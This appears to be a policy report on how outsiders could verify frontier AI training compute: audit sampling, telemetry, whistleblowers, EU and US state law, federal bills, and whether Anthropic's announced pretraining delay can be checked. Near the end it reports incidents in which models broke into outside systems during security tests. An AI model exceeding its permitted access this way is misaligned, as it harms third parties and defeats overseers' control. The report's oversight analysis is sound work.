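| 2.5% | 119 | The example run among 4 million H100-equivalents |
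| 0.73% | 409 | A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same fleet |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | |

The number of checks an auditor needs depends on the share of records that are false, not on the size of the fleet. Cankaya and colleagues put the number at 3,200 for a 96% chance of detecting misreporting if 0.1% of records are false.

The figures in the last column apply only if the auditor samples accelerator-hours rather than jobs. A scheduler that starts 30,000 jobs a day would record 3 million in 100 days, and the example run might be one of them. Checking 119 random jobs would almost certainly miss it. But the run would take up 2.5% of the fleet's accelerator-hours, so a random sample of 119 accelerator-hours would probably include at least one from the run.

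Less reliable checks require a larger sample. If each check detected a false record only 43% of the time, as the telemetry classifier did on its hardest cases, the auditor would need 278 checks instead of 119. At that classifier's false-positive rate, the 278 checks would also produce about eight false alarms, which the auditor would have to resolve with other evidence.

The operator should hand over hashes of all its records before the auditor draws the sample, so that it cannot change a record after learning which ones the auditor has picked.

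### Inspectors and employees

The least technical checks are the most readily available. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could start counting chips and checking serial numbers within a year. The auditor could then compare the serial numbers with the machines in the scheduler's records. Cameras could show whether anyone removed chips or changed the network between visits. These checks make the inventory used in every other check more reliable, but they don't show what the chips computed.

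People who work on a hidden run could report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a team of 30, it would be 26%. But decisions to report are not independent, and an operator could choose a small group of loyal employees, so Baker and colleagues consider the reliability of whistleblowing unclear. It could also become less reliable as AI takes over more of the work.

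One proposal for making reporting safer is to have all relevant employees regularly visit an office run by the auditor, for the same length of time, so that the employer can't tell who reported something. Employees could also check the company's declarations about their own work and say whether they were accurate. Interviews may reveal a problem even if nobody intends to report one, for example when engineers give different accounts of what a cluster was doing.

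### Combining the checks

Baker and colleagues group their proposals into six layers: chip security features, network monitors, external sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Re-execution belongs with the sensors, because sensors can detect missing work but can't confirm that declared work is genuine. Each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. If three independent layers each missed a violation one time in five, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time.

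The layers are not fully independent, though. A chip missing from the inventory could escape the logs, sensors and re-execution. But defeating a technical check usually takes more people, which gives whistleblower programs a better chance of exposing the evasion. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

Scher and Thiergart combine the methods by elimination. The auditor first rules out hardware that could not take part in a large run, then checks each remaining group of chips with whichever method suits it, until too few unexplained hours are left for a violation. They argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

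An auditor could already do a modest version of this with the cooperation of a company such as Google. The auditor could reconcile the accelerator-hours, use telemetry to find jobs that are recorded as inference but look like training, and question the engineers responsible for the largest ones. Such an audit would probably catch a poorly hidden run, but it would be much less effective against an operator willing to falsify its telemetry.

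### Secrets, privacy and security

The main objection to re-execution is that it requires access to code and models, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this a major downside and warn that in some futures governments may guard this information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

The proposed protection against leaks is to let very little information out of the trusted cluster. Even 3,000 yes-or-no results take up less than 400 bytes, while a model with 6 trillion parameters takes up 12 terabytes. The operator could confirm that nothing else left the building. This seems to protect the model itself well but ideas less well, because a person who saw an important training method could remember it. Automated tests would reduce that risk, but they are less flexible than a human investigator.

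Confidential computing could offer similar protection without a separate cluster. This chip feature runs only a program that both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But in April 2026 Ansari wrote that the GPU versions did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, such as frontier training.

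Telemetry and current sensors can reveal confidential information even though they don't read code or data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite several studies that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and parameters of AI models or to reconstruct users' text. An auditor should therefore analyze detailed readings on site and take away only the result.

Checking inference by repeating it also raises a privacy concern for customers, because the operator has to keep users' prompts, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping only a random sample, deleting it after a few days, or letting large customers store their own data. They also consider exempting small customers, which would protect privacy but leave more computation unchecked. They estimate that storing the data would add only around 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

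Finally, an auditor's device could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, public designs that both sides can inspect, keeping the devices off the internet, and taking apart a random sample of them. Publishing the designs would also help a dishonest operator look for weaknesses, so they suggest keeping some of the tests secret.

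## Who has the right to see the records

An auditor can check job records only if someone provides them. As of December 2026, no US law gives an outsider a routine right to inspect them. The European Union has broader powers, but only over the companies that develop models. Most rules on frontier AI instead require developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company assesses and limits the risks of its models. A developer can usually publish such a framework without disclosing job records. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on requiring such frameworks.

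### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it. It must also keep technical documentation of how much computation the training used, how long it took, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

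If the developer does not know how much energy the model used, the act allows an estimate based on the computing resources. A regulator could not use that estimate as an independent check on the declared computation, because both figures would come from the same information.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe two ways to estimate training computation. The first starts from chip-hours, so an auditor could check it against job records. The second requires no information about chips at all:

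computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The developer may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. For the example run, that permits an error of about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is as much compute as a whole run at California's threshold.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Article 91 of the act lets it demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include scheduler logs if it needed them to test a declared figure. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and request access to source code. Neither article mentions visits to data centers. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

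The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) puts the number of recipients at over 30 and describes questions about safety, copyright and transparency, but none about job records. The office may also lack the staff to analyze such records in bulk. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

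These powers apply to whoever provides the model. Amazon would be subject to them for models it developed itself, but not for models that customers trained on chips rented from it. The act also largely exempts research and development on models not yet on the market. The Commission is therefore best placed to question the declared figure for a model it already knows about. It would probably need a tip to learn of an undeclared run, perhaps through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

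### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law does not require them to publish how much computation a model took, and no agency has a standing right to inspect the developers' job records.

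The state's attorney general can sue a developer for violations, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could subpoena scheduler logs during an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

Without job records, the state also cannot easily check whether a model is over the threshold. California counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU guidelines generally count. Leaving out that compute would reduce the hypothetical model's total from 10.3 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold, and its developer could conclude in good faith that the law did not apply.

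New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), large developers will have to register, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Before either state's law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the bills behind them as focused on published safety plans. Incident reports would not reveal a training run that had no such incident.

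Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Whether an auditor needs job records will depend partly on what the company has promised. Anthropic's framework, for example, once called for new tests whenever the computation behind its models had grown by a set factor. To check a promise like that, an auditor has to know how much computation each model took. But an auditor who starts from the company's own list of models could still miss one that isn't on it.

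### The 2023 order and the role of cloud providers

The executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 required developers to report on the training of models that used more than 10^26 operations, and required owners of computing clusters to report the location and capacity of any cluster that could do more than 10^20 operations a second. The example run's 100,000 H100s peak at 0.99 × 10^20 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so whether they exceeded the cluster threshold would have depended on the number format.

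The order also called for rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed such rules in 2024 but had not completed them when the order ended. The proposed rules would not have covered American customers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the requirements to domestic customers who use enough computing for frontier training.

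*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only two would require cloud providers to check their customers, while seven include on-site inspectors and five include reports on how computing is used.

### Bills in Congress

Three bills would give the federal government much more power over frontier AI, but none is law. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

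| Bill | Who would test models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government sets safety standards, can block a release and can limit how fast development proceeds |

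In that comparison, all the duties fall on companies that develop models. None of the three bills appears to require a cloud provider to record or report its customers' training runs. The bills would cover Google and Meta for their own models, but not a company that only rented out accelerators.

The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to compute records because it would let the government require limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is the most obvious input, and a regulator could not enforce a limit on it without measuring it. Evaluators inside a developer might be able to see its scheduler, including jobs on rented chips, but they would still need the cloud providers' records to confirm that the developer had shown them every cluster. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt development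 almost immediately.

Federal law could also affect what states may demand. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have required independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. FAI, a think tank, noted that the bill would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills.

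Revenue limits could leave another gap. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so a lab with plenty of investors' money but no product could train a very large model without being covered. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws have no such minimum for their basic category of frontier developer.

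### Could anyone check Anthropic's training delay?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the main training run, which comes before refinement with methods such as reinforcement learning. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as a voluntary step toward the kind of legislation he proposes. According to the announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident prompted it. The reproduced passage offers no records or other way to check that the delay is real.

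Electricity use would be poor evidence because the run had not started, so there was no drop in load. An outsider would have to compare the actual load with what it would have been if training had begun. The difference depends on what the chips did instead. The table gives this difference for the example run and for a 450 MW run, roughly the size the growth trend implies for late 2026.

| What the chips do during the delay | Example run | 450 MW run | Energy difference over six weeks, 450 MW run |
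|---|---|---|---|
| Sit idle with no model loaded | 85 MW less | 350 MW less | 350 GWh |
| Serve users at 80% of training power | 22 MW less | 90 MW less | 90 GWh |
| Run experiments and smaller training jobs | About the same | About the same | About zero |

A company that pays for hundreds of thousands of accelerators is unlikely to leave them idle, and Anthropic says that its smaller-scale research continues, so the last two rows are the realistic ones. Anthropic rents from several providers, including Amazon, Google and SpaceX, so any difference would be spread across their totals. Even 350 GWh is less than the possible rounding error in Google's annual figure. The 2026 totals will not appear until well into 2027.

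Fast meters could be more informative. If they covered every site Anthropic uses and detected no large training rhythm for six weeks, that would be good evidence of a delay. But no outsider has such meters, and a detected rhythm would not show who was training or which model they were training.

The release date of the next model is another weak clue. The example run takes 100 days on 100,000 H100s, so a model of that size released in February could not have started training on them in January. But 450 MW of the same chips would finish the run in about 24 days.

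Three kinds of record together could settle the question:

- **Cloud contracts and bills** would list every cluster that Anthropic rented during the delay. They would have to come from all its providers.
- **Anthropic's scheduler records** would show the large jobs on those clusters and how many accelerators each one used.
- **Checkpoint records** would separate pretraining, which normally starts from fresh parameters, from later work on an existing model. A very large job that loaded no earlier checkpoint would need an explanation.

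The auditor could rule out a run the size of the example without accounting for every accelerator-hour. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s, which would provide 1.2 billion accelerator-hours in six weeks. The first six weeks of the example run would take 101 million of those, or 8%. If the auditor could use the records to account for more than 92% of the hours, too few would remain for a run of that size. Anthropic has since rented more capacity, so the auditor would now have to account for a larger share.

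The harder problem may be deciding what counts as a delay. Developers train smaller models to choose the settings for a large one, and can reasonably call this research. An auditor and Anthropic would have to agree in advance how large an experiment could be before it counted as pretraining.

### What outside reviewers have seen

Anthropic already lets outsiders examine some of its internal information, but the access has varied. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, published a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, so they had no separate access to scheduler logs, cloud bills or other compute records.

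The report was not designed to account for computation either. The section that METR reviewed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has headings on topics including hidden capabilities, monitoring of internal use and the security of model weights, but none on checking training runs against available chips. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though METR says nothing was redacted.

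METR had much better access for a second review, published two weeks later, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the company shared a private version of the report and "extensive other non-public data". It is unclear from that description whether Anthropic shared compute records. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

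Sharing records with an outsider can also reveal mistakes in a company's own searches. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models might have reached the internet during security tests, and found three incidents in which they had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR. A company asked for a complete list of its training jobs could also leave some out by accident.

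Amodei proposes stronger access, in which outside evaluators work inside a company and see roughly what an employee can. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. At a company with a searchable job database like Google's, this access might be enough to find a large training run. It would be less useful if the company limited job records to a few teams, so an agreement should explicitly cover scheduler and billing records.

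Other companies may soon allow more outside review. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). In a letter to Senate leaders that September, a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) had argued that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow and that audits should be mandatory.

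The six companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which supply much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. An auditor hired by either developer would therefore need the developer's help or the cloud provider's consent to compare the developer's job records with the provider's bills.
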